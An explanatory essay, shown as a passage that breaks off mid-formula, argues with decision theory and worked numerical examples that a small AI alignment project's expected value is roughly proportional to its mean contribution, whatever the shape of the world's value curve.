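# Why one project's expected contribution to AI alignment is roughly linear in progress, whatever the shape of the global value curve

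## What the argument claims

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers in the field often have to choose between incremental work and a long shot. Incremental work improves methods that already function to some degree, and it has a good chance of a modest result. A long shot aims for a result that would change the field, but it will probably fail. Some researchers believe that alignment work is valuable only if a great deal of it gets done, so a modest result is worth almost nothing. This belief seems to favor the long shot.

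According to an argument from decision theory, one project's expected value is close to proportional to the progress it makes on average, because the project is tiny next to the field as a whole. This holds whether the world's gains from alignment come early, late or all at once.

In December 2025, this choice divided researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks in full, after disappointing progress, and now preferred problems on which it could measure results. The team still counted the ambitious goal as "one bet among several", but thought that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that "the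 point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs", though Gao granted that full understanding might be impossible.

Neither essay bases its argument on how the world's gains depend on total progress, though *What do paradigm shifts look like* comes closer to doing so. It says that alignment may need a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress, and that the choice between chasing metrics and "mostly fund[ing] things that are long shots" depends partly on whether small improvements help bring about that shift.

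People disagree about how much of the benefit of alignment is still to come. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the label "all-or-nothing" in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they deny that a "mostly aligned" AI would bring a mostly good outcome, which implies that most of the benefit comes when alignment is nearly complete. Others think we already have most of the benefit. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment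 research at Anthropic, told the same outlet that the field is still working "on easy mode", since models are not yet really superhuman.

If the argument is right, a person choosing a project can leave this disagreement unresolved.

### Progress, value and spread

*Progress* here means the state of alignment knowledge and technique when the world needs it, on a scale where 1 is what the rest of the field is expected to deliver on average. The *value curve*, V(x), gives the value of the world's outcome when total progress is x. In its simplest form, it gives the probability that things go well. Its *slope*, V′(x), is the rate at which additional progress adds value at that point.

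A curve is *convex* where it gets steeper as progress accumulates and *concave* where it gets flatter. It is *threshold-shaped* if it jumps from failure to success at a single point. A project's *contribution*, d, is how much it changes total progress compared with a world where nobody does the project. Before the work starts, d is uncertain.

Suppose the field's progress stands at 1 and a very large project can choose between two options. One adds half a unit of progress for certain, and the other has an even chance of adding a whole unit or nothing. Both options have a *mean* of 0.5, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. They differ in *variance*, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance of the results from their mean. The variance is 0 for the certain option and 0.25 for the even chance.

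The invented curves below give the probability of a good outcome at each level of progress. The sure option takes the world to progress 1.5. The even chance takes it to 1 or 2, so its value, shown in the last column, is the average of the values at those two levels.

| Value curve | At progress 1 | At progress 1.5 | At progress 2 | Even chance of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
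| Convex | 10% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Concave | 40% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Threshold at 1.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

On the straight line, the two options tie. On the convex curve, the even chance wins by 30% to 20%, because the second half-unit of progress is worth more than the first. With the threshold, the sure half-unit achieves nothing, because the world falls short with or without it, while the gamble gives a 50% chance of a good future. Long shots therefore appeal to people who believe that alignment is close to all-or-nothing and that the field is on course to fall short, since they expect careful incremental work to end in failure anyway. On the concave curve, the sure half-unit wins by 70% to 60%.

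The arithmetic is right, but the project in it is enormous. If it succeeds, it doubles everything that the rest of the field delivers. Real projects look more like these three:

- The *safe project* adds 0.001 for certain.
- The *moderate gamble* adds 0.01 with a chance of 1 in 10, and otherwise nothing.
- The *large gamble* adds 0.5 with a chance of 1 in 500, and otherwise nothing.

All three projects have the same mean contribution, 0.001, or a thousandth of what everyone else is expected to deliver. In a field of a thousand equally productive people, that is about one person's share. The variances are 0 for the safe project, 0.000009 for the moderate gamble and 0.000499 for the large one. The large gamble is unusual despite its modest mean, because a success would equal half of what the rest of the field achieves.

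### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has four premises.

1. The project is small. Every contribution it could plausibly make is short against the distance over which the slope of the value curve changes much.
2. Over that short range the slope is nearly constant, so the stretch of curve that the project can reach is close to a straight line.
3. How well the project turns out is independent of whatever sets the slope, such as how hard alignment is or how much everyone else achieves.
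4. Only the world's outcome counts, and the person choosing ranks options by their mean value.

It follows that the expected gain from the project is roughly the slope times the mean contribution:

E[V(x + d)] − V(x) ≈ V′(x) · E[d]

where E stands for the mean. Variance appears nowhere on the right-hand side. Nor does the bend of the curve, and this is why the conclusion holds in both directions. A convex curve gives a small project no reason to seek variance, and a concave curve gives it no reason to avoid variance. Two small projects with the same mean contribution are worth about the same. If their means differ, the one with the higher mean is better.

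For a smooth curve, the second premise nearly restates the first. But if the curve has a jump at a known place within a project's reach, the premise fails, whatever the project's size. People who believe in a threshold will say this is their situation. The usual reply is that nobody knows where the jump is, and that a threshold in an unknown place affects a decision the way a slope would.

The third premise can fail for a method that works only if alignment turns out to be easy, because the method then makes progress only in cases where that progress may hardly be needed. In that case, the mean contribution is an inaccurate measure of the method's value, however small the project is.

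The last premise excludes two kinds of motive. The first is a preference for or against risk itself. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, calls an agent *risk-neutral* if it is indifferent between options with the same expected payoff, *risk-averse* if it prefers the safe one and *risk-seeking* if it prefers the gamble, with payoffs measured in whatever the agent values. The premise requires risk neutrality with payoffs measured by the value of the world's outcome. The second kind of motive is personal. A researcher who needs a publication this year has a good reason to prefer the safe project, and one who wants to found a new field has a reason to prefer the large gamble, but neither reason concerns V.

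The argument does not settle how much progress to expect from each project, and much of the real dispute is about that. In an online thread, the researcher Braun wished that the median AI safety researcher were "much more ambitious", and named deep learning theory and some interpretability work among the long shots worth trying. One reply held that interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because the people in it could have done something better, and that its air of ambition had made the research worse. Braun answered that the two of them probably disagreed about how far the expected value of ambitious work exceeds that of incremental work. The argument implies that this is the right question to disagree about. A long shot can easily have the higher expected progress, and a small project should then choose it, but the belief that alignment is all-or-nothing gives a small project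 no additional reason to do so.

A small contribution can still be worth a lot, because the argument claims only that expected value is roughly linear in the contribution, and the line can be steep. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. Using a model it calls extremely naive, the post estimates that one additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that career saves nearly 400,000 lives in expectation. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the career would still look very good.

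The slope also differs from the average, and people who estimate the value of a safety career can confuse the two. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* originally divided a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that the chance of success with 500 people is surely much more than half the chance with 1,000, so one more person adds less than the average person does. The author accepted the point and added a correction. The objection amounts to saying that the curve is concave, which lowers the value of every small project by the same proportion and does not change their ranking.

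### From donations to research

The argument comes from charitable giving. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that a donor whose gifts are small relative to the causes should give everything to one of them. A small gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the best cause for the first dollar is also the best for the last. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof, which replaces the value function with its linear approximation and shows that the best plan is to put all the money where the slope is greatest. The proof requires a smooth value function and small gifts, and it fails for donors who get satisfaction or reputation from the number of charities they support. It also applies to donated time, which is close to a researcher's choice of project.

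Landsburg used linearity to decide how to divide a gift. In 2012, Carl Shulman applied it to risk in *Salary or startup?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. His example is Sam, a Google engineer tempted to found a company. A study of American startups with venture capital, by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, had found that founding teams earned $9.2 million on average from their shares, but that the founders' stake came to less than $1 million at two thirds of the companies. For somebody who wants the money for personal consumption, standard estimates of risk aversion reduce the value of that prospect by over 90%, because a tenth pair of shoes does its owner little good. Donations can keep their value better, since a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. Shulman reasoned that so long as Sam's gifts stay small relative to the cause, $1,000 for certain is worth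 about as much as a 1 in 10 chance of $10,000, which has the same odds as the moderate gamble.

Tomasik (2013) called the position altruistic risk neutrality and argued that it roughly holds for donors to large charities that can easily absorb more money. Donors to small start-up charities should instead be risk-averse, because the first money determines whether the project gets going at all and later money matters much less. Returns eventually diminish even for large sums spread across many charities. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. Whether a gift counts as small therefore depends on where it goes. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, set out the reasoning for investors but rejected it because altruists' fortunes rise and fall together with the market.

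A later career guide, 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, includes both the principle and its limit. It recommends a 10% chance of saving 200 lives over a 90% chance of saving 10, and calls it reasonable to give up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million. It expresses doubt about giving up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. However, the two swaps differ in more than scale, because the first doubles the expected sum while the second leaves it unchanged. A strictly risk-neutral donor would therefore have no reason to make the second swap either.

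The argument extends easily to alignment. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* criticised donors who prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which it credits with fairly reliably saving a life for around $3,000, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to keep human-level AI from causing human extinction. It considered these donors too cautious, like Shulman's engineer, because linear reasoning allowed them to take a gamble with a higher mean. A researcher who thinks that alignment is all-or-nothing is instead tempted to accept a lower mean for a wider spread. If value is linear in progress, this is a mistake for the same reason as the donors' caution, since both give up expected value.

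## The calculation for a smooth value curve

Real value curves bend, so a project's value is only approximately proportional to its mean contribution. The error depends on how much the curve bends over the amount of progress one project can add, and we can estimate it with basic calculus.

### Slope, curvature and size

Start with total progress at x and a project that changes it to x + d. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point, writes the new value as the old value plus corrections:

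V(x + d) = V(x) + V′(x) · d + ½ · V″(x) · d² + …

The correction in d follows a straight line with the curve's slope at x. The correction in d² accounts for the change in slope along the way. V″(x) is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes. It is positive where the curve is convex and negative where it is concave. The factor of ½ arises because the slope changes gradually, so its average change over the distance d is only about half its final change. The remaining corrections involve d³ and higher powers, and they hardly matter for small d.

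Nobody knows d before the work starts, so the next step is to take the mean of both sides:

E[V(x + d)] − V(x) ≈ V′(x) · E[d] + ½ · V″(x) · E[d²]

The left side is the project's expected gain. On the right, slope times mean contribution is the linear result. The other term is half the curvature times the mean of the squared contribution, which depends on spread because the mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. If two projects have the same mean, their values differ, to this accuracy, by half the curvature times the difference between their variances.

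If we divide every contribution a project might make by ten and keep the probabilities the same, its mean contribution falls tenfold, and so does the slope term. Each squared contribution falls a hundredfold, and so does the curvature term. For the moderate gamble, E[d] falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and E[d²] falls from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. The curvature term is therefore ten times smaller relative to the slope term than it was before.

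Dividing the curvature term by the slope term gives a test of whether a project is small:

(V″(x) / V′(x)) · E[d²] / (2 · E[d])

The linear estimate is good if the absolute value of this ratio is far below 1. A ratio of 0.03 means the bend adds about 3% to the project's value, and a ratio of −0.03 means it subtracts about 3%.

V″/V′ depends only on the curve and measures how fast the curve's slope changes relative to the slope itself. E[d²]/(2E[d]) depends only on the project. If the project delivers either a fixed amount or nothing, this ratio equals half that amount, because the chance of success cancels. The ratio is 0.0005 for the safe project, 0.005 for the moderate gamble and 0.25 for the large gamble, although all three have the same mean. A low chance of success therefore doesn't make a project small. If the large gamble's chance of success fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, its mean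 would fall tenfold, but the test result would stay the same.

### The same calculation in economics

Economists know this result as the Arrow–Pratt approximation, after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, who developed it independently in the 1960s. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, studied the *risk premium*, the sum of money that a person would give up to be rid of a gamble. If u is the person's utility function for money, the premium is roughly

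½ · (−u″ / u′) · variance

Krause's lecture slides, *Risk aversion*, derive this by expanding the utility of the gamble up to the curvature term and the utility of a slightly reduced safe sum up to the slope term. They then set the two expansions equal and solve for the reduction.

The formula applies to research if V replaces u and progress replaces money. On a concave value curve the premium is positive, so it is worth giving up a little mean progress for certainty. On a convex curve the premium is negative, so it is worth giving up some mean progress for spread, up to half of V″/V′ times the variance.

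*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) states the standard result that anyone who maximises expected utility and chooses from a finite menu of sufficiently small gambles will behave almost as if risk-neutral and take the one with the highest mean. This is because, as with the projects above, the allowance for spread shrinks with the square of the stakes.

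A "sufficiently small" change can be larger than one might expect. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* credits Arrow with proving that expected-utility maximizers are nearly risk-neutral when stakes are tiny. It argues that this also holds for sizable stakes, so the curvature of utility can't plausibly explain why people dislike risks of $10, $100 or even $1,000. These sums are small compared with the range of wealth over which a person's utility curve bends much. For a researcher, the comparable range is the amount of progress over which the world's prospects change much.

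Watt and Gunby (2021) point out in *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks* that the Arrow–Pratt formula is valid only for small risks, and a small variance doesn't guarantee a small risk. In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Ewald (2026) constructed gambles with a mean of zero that have a rare loss of fixed size and a small gain otherwise. As the loss gets rarer, the variance goes to zero, but the formula's percentage error does not. With logarithmic utility and a possible loss of half one's wealth, the true premium by Ewald's expression is about one and a half times the Arrow–Pratt figure, even in the limit where the loss almost never happens. Pratt had excluded such gambles by assuming that the average cubed deviation becomes negligible next to the variance, which isn't true of a rare event of fixed size.

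The large gamble has this form, with a rare gain in place of the rare loss, so its tiny variance doesn't make it small.

### The foot of the S-curve

People who think that alignment will probably fail often picture an S-shaped curve. At the bottom, or *foot*, success is very unlikely and more progress seems to change nothing. The curve then climbs steeply through the middle and flattens where success is almost certain.

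Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a curve in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber, who has invested in a trading-drone company whose leader doesn't take security seriously, tells Coral, a security expert, that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that extra effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. A few well-received tips might improve odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1. That is a fivefold improvement, but the chance still rounds to 0.0%. Coral says that a project with a 15% chance would be on the part of the curve where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold multiplication would raise that project's chance to about 47%.

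The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p/(1 − p), and their logarithm is the *log-odds*. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a post about estimating extinction risk, explains that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter more than it appears to. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the *bit*, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 3.3 bits, while going from 50% to 50.9%, also a rise of 0.9 percentage points, adds about 0.05.

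In April 2022 Yudkowsky, by then very pessimistic, proposed in a half-joking essay that people should measure their contributions in log-odds of human survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival counts as one bit, even if the chance still rounds to 0%. People who disagree about the overall danger may also be able to agree that a new technique doubles the odds, although this raises an optimist's estimate from 50% to 67% and a pessimist's from 1% to 2%.

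The linear argument is weakest at the foot of a curve of this kind, because the curvature there is greatest relative to the slope. The pessimist's case for long shots is therefore strongest at the foot.

The curve's formula shows how much this reasoning can be worth. Suppose that the odds grow exponentially with progress, at a rate r. The probability of success then follows a logistic curve, with

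V′ = r · V · (1 − V)

Differentiating once more gives

V″ = r · V′ · (1 − 2V)

and therefore

V″ / V′ = r · (1 − 2V)

Since V lies between 0 and 1, this can never exceed r. If the chance of success falls from 1% to one in a million, the slope and the curvature both become about ten thousand times smaller, so their ratio barely changes. Every small project is then worth about ten thousand times less, but the order of preference among them stays almost the same, so the fall gives little reason to choose the gamble over the safe project. It is a good reason to ask whether alignment work is the best use of one's time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, since the curve is steepest there.

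### The safe project against the moderate gamble

Suppose the probability of success is 1% at x = 1 and the odds double with every 0.1 of progress, which is a tenth of what the rest of the field is expected to deliver. The odds at x = 1 are 1 to 99, and their growth rate r is ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.93.

The slope is 6.93 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0686, and V″/V′ is 6.93 × 0.98 = 6.79. Multiplying 6.79 by the project factors found earlier gives a smallness ratio of 0.0034 for the safe project and 0.034 for the moderate gamble. The bend should therefore favor the moderate gamble by about 3%.

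The curve is simple enough to check this without any approximation:

| | Safe project | Moderate gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Progress if it succeeds | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| Factor by which the odds grow | 2^0.01 = 1.00696 | 2^0.1 = 1.07177 |
| New probability of a good outcome | 1.00689% | 1.07100% |
| Gain if it succeeds, in millionths | 68.9 | 710.0 |
| Chance of success | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected gain, in millionths | 68.9 | 71.0 |

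The moderate gamble's expected contribution is 3.1% larger than the other project's. The linear estimate is 68.6 millionths for both projects. Adding the curvature term raises it to 68.9 millionths for the other project and 70.9 millionths for the moderate gamble, so the higher-order corrections add almost nothing.

If the safe project's mean is 4% higher, so that it adds 0.00104 for certain, its expected gain rises to 71.6 millionths and it beats the gamble. It breaks even with the gamble if it adds 0.00103. Nobody can forecast a research project's progress to within 4%, or anywhere near it, so in practice the choice will depend on the estimates of mean progress rather than the convexity of the curve.

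Lowering the chance of success at x = 1 to one in a million, with the same growth rate, only raises the gamble's advantage from 3.1% to 3.2%. With a 99% chance of success, the curve is concave and the gamble is worth 3% less than the safe project.

The moderate gamble's ratio would reach 1 only on a much steeper curve, where the odds double with every 0.0034 or so of progress, which is the work of three or four people in a field of a thousand. The climb from 1% to 99% would then take less than 5% of the progress the rest of the field delivers. Someone who thinks that spread counts strongly in the moderate gamble's favor has to believe that the curve is about thirty times as steep as the one in the example and that the field is at the bottom of it.

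The large gamble has a ratio of 1.7, so the approximation doesn't work for it, and its value has to be calculated directly from the curve.

### Should anyone maximise log-odds?

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, interpreted his proposal to mean that we should maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. If maximising log-odds is the goal itself rather than a way to keep score, the comparison between safe and risky projects changes.

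On a logistic curve, log-odds rise linearly with progress. Ranking projects by their average gain in log-odds therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average progress, whatever their size. In the example, the safe project adds 0.01 bits for certain, the moderate gamble has a one in ten chance of adding 0.1 bits, and the large gamble has a one in five hundred chance of adding 5 bits, so all three add 0.01 bits on average. On this measure, the linear argument would not depend on projects being small.

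Average log-odds are the wrong thing to maximise. Compare a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a lottery that gives either a 0.1% or a 1% chance with equal probability. The lottery gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. In log-odds, 0.1% is −9.96 bits and 1% is −6.63 bits, so the lottery averages −8.30 bits, which is lower than the −7.64 bits of the sure 0.5%. Maximising average log-odds would therefore mean choosing the sure option, despite its lower chance of survival.

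The score also depends on when someone calculates it. Before the lottery is settled, the chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. Afterwards, the average score is −8.30 bits. Finding out which chance applies lowers the expected score by 0.8 bits, although it doesn't make survival any less likely. A person who cared about the score for its own sake would have a reason to avoid learning how dangerous the situation was.

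Averaging bits penalises spread in the foot of the curve, even though spread has some value there, because below 50% equal steps in probability add fewer and fewer bits. For small projects the penalty is trivial, as in the 3% difference between the moderate gamble and the safe project. But the lottery's outcomes are 3.3 bits apart, which on the example curve is a third of a unit of progress, or the work of more than three hundred average researchers.

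A better defence of log-odds is that they can be a useful short-term guide. People who expect many later chances to multiply the odds may do well to increase the log-odds now, much as a gambler with many bets ahead stakes only part of the bankroll on each. But this makes sense only because it leads to a higher probability of survival in the end, so that probability should decide choices under risk.

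### Where the approximation fails

The smallness test compares the curvature term with the slope term, so it doesn't help when a project is about as likely to do harm as good. Suppose a project is equally likely to add 0.01 or subtract 0.01. Its mean contribution is zero, but on the example curve its expected gain is 23 millionths, all from the curvature. That is a third of the safe project's expected gain. A guaranteed contribution of only 0.00034 would produce the same gain, but the linear estimate of zero is still plainly wrong.

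*Long-tailed* contributions, where very large results are rare but not rare enough to ignore, cause a different problem. Suppose a project always adds at least 0.00033, and the chance of exceeding a given size falls by a factor of eight whenever that size quadruples. Its mean is 0.001, like that of the three running examples, but the mean of its square is infinite. The curvature term is then infinite too, which can't be right, because no project can raise a probability by more than 1. Calculated directly from the example curve, the project's value is about a fifth higher than the safe project's. So the linear estimate is moderately wrong, but the curvature term is useless as a correction, because the expansion describes the curve near x and is unreliable for results far from it.

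The approximation can also fail if the curve has a *kink*, where the slope changes abruptly although the value doesn't. Suppose that progress is worth nothing until it reaches 1.005 and then adds value at a steady rate. With progress at 1, the safe project gets the world to 1.001 and is worth nothing. The moderate gamble has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 1.01, so it is worth something, but this can't be predicted from the slope and curvature at x = 1, which are both zero. If both projects were small enough, neither could reach this kink. But if a kink lies exactly where progress now stands, a project that might either help or harm has a different slope for gains than for losses, however small the project is.

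A jump within a project's reach breaks the approximation too, however small the project is.

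## When success needs a threshold that nobody can locate

If alignment succeeds only once progress passes a certain point, the value curve is flat on both sides of that point, so the linear estimate of every small project's value is zero.

But nobody knows where the threshold is, so a person choosing a project has to average over all the places it might be. The average of many value curves that each jump at a different threshold can be a smooth curve.

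### From a step to a slope

Let T be the level of progress at which failure turns into success. We don't know T, so we describe our beliefs about it with a probability density f. The chance that T lies in a short interval starting at x is f(x) times the length of the interval. Let F(x) be the chance that T is at or below x, which is the chance that progress of x is enough. F is therefore the *expected success curve*, which gives the probability of success at each level of progress, averaged over our uncertainty about T.

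A project that adds d turns failure into success only if T is above x but no higher than x + d. The chance of that is

F(x + d) − F(x) ≈ f(x) · d

The density f(x) replaces the slope V′(x), and the approximation is good if f changes little between x and x + d.

Suppose the rest of the field delivers progress of exactly 1. The table gives the chance that each of the three example projects gets the world over the threshold, depending on how far above 1 the threshold is.

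| Distance to the threshold | Safe project | Moderate gamble | Large gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | 100% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If we knew which row we were in, the choice would usually be easy. But if every distance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, all three projects have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference. The threshold has a 0.1% chance of being within reach of the safe project, which is certain to work. It has a 1% chance of being within reach of the moderate gamble, which works one time in ten, and a 50% chance of being within reach of the large gamble, which works one time in 500.

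A project will almost certainly not affect whether the field succeeds, because the field would either have succeeded without it or failed despite it. But there is a small chance that the field would have fallen just short without the project and succeeds because of it, and doubling the project's contribution doubles that chance.

A modest result has a small chance of getting us over the threshold, even though it would make no difference at nearly every place where the threshold could be. Calling the result worthless is a mistake because it rounds that chance down to zero, and a long shot's chance of making the difference is just as small.

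### Problems of unknown difficulty

A project's value now depends on f, and it's not obvious what f should look like for a problem nobody has solved. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed an answer in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). Its examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. We can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, but we may not even know the order of magnitude of the cost of solving these problems.

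The model assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, and that effort achieves nothing until it reaches that level, when it solves the problem completely. Cotton-Barratt measured effort in resources spent, but the same formulas apply to progress if our beliefs about the threshold are equally vague when it is measured that way.

The first version of the model is for people who know essentially nothing about the problem's difficulty. They should start from a *scale-free* prior, one that favors no particular order of magnitude, which must be a power law. Once the world has put z units of effort into the problem without success, the updated beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, and the next unit has a chance of about α/z of solving it, where α determines how thick the distribution's tail is. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this model for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI.

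Real beliefs usually don't follow a Pareto distribution. It implies that the solution could come at any minute, but people can often see that they aren't that close. It also implies that every problem has a solution.

The second version asks for less. It applies when there is no difficulty X for which we would put more than about 30% on the true difficulty lying between X and 10X. If we plot such beliefs on a logarithmic scale, they form a broad and fairly smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaced the hump with a flat box, which runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, a, to the highest, b. A distribution of this kind is *log-uniform*: every doubling within the box is equally likely to contain the threshold. The chance of success at x is the fraction of the box that lies below x:

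F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

If w stands for the width of the box, ln(b/a), the slope is

f(x) = 1 / (x · w)

The box is crude, and in Cotton-Barratt's illustration it is off by up to about a factor of two in the central range. But it requires only two guesses, and most people find it easier to guess an upper limit for a problem's difficulty than to guess α.

If the world has reached z without solving the problem, we can rule out the part of the box below z and spread its probability over the rest. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds then rises from 1/(z · ln(b/a)) to 1/(z · ln(b/z)). For example, if the box runs from 0.1 to 10 and the field has reached 0.3 without success, f rises by about 31% at every point above 0.3. This makes all small projects more valuable by the same proportion, so it doesn't help us choose among them.

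The same goes for the possibility that the problem has no solution. In a comment under the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if a solution exists with probability p, the work is worth p times what it would be worth if we were sure one existed.

### The three projects under wide uncertainty

Suppose the threshold is log-uniform between 0.1 and 10, so the field might need anywhere from a tenth of the progress we expect from it to ten times as much. At x = 1 the chance of success is 50%, and the slope is 1/ln(100), or about 0.217. The linear estimate gives each of the three projects an expected gain of 217 millionths.

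The safe project's exact gain is ln(1.001)/ln(100), or 217.0 millionths. The moderate gamble's is a tenth of ln(1.01)/ln(100), or 216.1 millionths, and the large gamble's is ln(1.5)/ln(100) divided by 500, or 176.1 millionths. The moderate gamble is therefore worth about 0.4% less than the safe project, and the large gamble about 19% less.

The box makes the threshold equally likely to fall in each doubling of progress, so going from 0.5 to 1 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1 to 2, although the second step takes twice as much progress. The expected success curve is therefore concave, even though each possible curve behind it is a step. This may surprise people who expect a threshold to favor long shots. Under the Pareto model the curve flattens somewhat faster, since its curvature is −(1 + α)/x times its slope, compared with −1/x for the box.

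These percentages don't depend on the width of the range. The range from 0.1 to 10 is too narrow for Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, because each factor of ten contains half the probability. If we widen it to 0.01 to 100, all three projects lose half their value, but the moderate gamble is still worth 0.4% less than the safe project.

Pessimists will want a distribution centered well above the progress the field will deliver. Suppose someone's best guess for the threshold is 10, and their beliefs about its natural logarithm form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They would think there is about a two-in-three chance that the threshold is between 3.7 and 27. The chance of success at x = 1 is then about 1%, as in the earlier logistic example.

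| Expected gain, in millionths | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 | Bell curve around 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 217.0 | 28.2 |
| Moderate gamble | 216.1 | 28.3 |
| Large gamble | 176.1 | 36.5 |

For the pessimist, the density is still rising at x = 1, so the expected success curve is convex there and a wider spread of outcomes has some value. The moderate gamble gains 0.6% over the safe project, too little to affect a real decision. The large gamble gains about 30%, which could matter. Believing in a threshold therefore gives the pessimist some reason to favor very large long shots, but almost none to favor ordinary ones.

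A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay supposed that the quality of the field's alignment research has to exceed some threshold T, that the possible quality follows a logistic distribution, and that additional research shifts the distribution's mean. If the mean is m and the scale is s, the log-odds of success are (m − T)/s, so each unit of research adds 1/s to the log-odds, wherever T is. This is the previous section's logistic curve with a growth rate of r = 1/s. The odds in that section's example doubled with every 0.1 of progress, which matches the view of someone who knows the threshold but is uncertain about the field's output, with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

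The commenter who objected to dividing a 10% chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers suggested spreading credence over doublings of the field's total effort, each of which might remove 5 to 10% of the remaining risk. Hazem (2026) used this rule in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, with a default of 5%, and found that nobody had measured the true figure. If failure is otherwise close to certain, a 5% cut is about five percentage points per doubling, the same rate that a log-uniform threshold over six factors of ten would give. The box from 0.1 to 10 gives a much more optimistic 15 percentage points per doubling.

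### The trouble with a best guess

The smoothing depends on using the whole distribution, but people often replace it with a single number. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse (posting as finm, 2024) described roughly this argument: the world isn't on track to solve some problem in time, our best guess is that one focused push would solve it, and so nearly all the value of a solution depends on the push. Moorhouse doubted that anyone makes this mistake so openly, but thought that people overestimate how likely they or their community are to make the difference, particularly on AI.

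We have good estimates of how hard some all-or-nothing projects are. Half a railway is useless, but its builders know within a factor of two or three what the whole line will cost. Moorhouse compared other problems to Fermat's last theorem as it might have looked to Fermat, who could not have known whether a proof needed six more months or three more centuries. On Cotton-Barratt's box, the chance that an additional contribution decides the matter is inversely proportional to the width of the box on the logarithmic scale, so the less we know about the difficulty, the less likely any particular contribution is to be decisive.

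In the running example, suppose someone treats their best guess for the threshold, 1.005, as certain. The moderate gamble then seems to have a 10% chance of saving the world. If their real uncertainty is log-uniform from 0.1 to 10, the chance is about 0.02%, so they overestimate the gamble's value by a factor of over 400.

Cotton-Barratt replied to Moorhouse that a best guess can also make work look less valuable than it is. If the guess implies that the work will fail even with our help, the work looks pointless, although the problem may be easier than we think. Moorhouse agreed. The safe project is an example. It is worthless if the threshold is exactly 1.005, but its real expected gain is 217 millionths, slightly more than that of the moderate gamble, which the same guess overvalues.

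Moorhouse recommended what he called moderate fatalism, which means accepting that one probably won't make the difference but working on the problem anyway if the small chance of success justifies the effort.

### When the outcome may be settled already

Two people can agree that the chance of success is 50% and still disagree about how much their work could change it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates this with a campaign for a bill in a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The bill has a 50% chance of passing in both versions, but lobbying the members looks much more useful in the first.

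Forethought's *hidden-difficulty model*, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato devised after a note by Cotton-Barratt, assumes that the outcome has some objective chance p. A unit of effort adds a fixed amount α to the log-odds of p, however hard the problem is. The probability therefore rises at a rate of α · p(1 − p) per unit of effort, which is again the slope of the logistic curve. Forethought calls this rate *movability*.

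We don't know p, so we have to average the movability over our beliefs about it. The mean of p² equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean, p̄. The expected movability is therefore

α · [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

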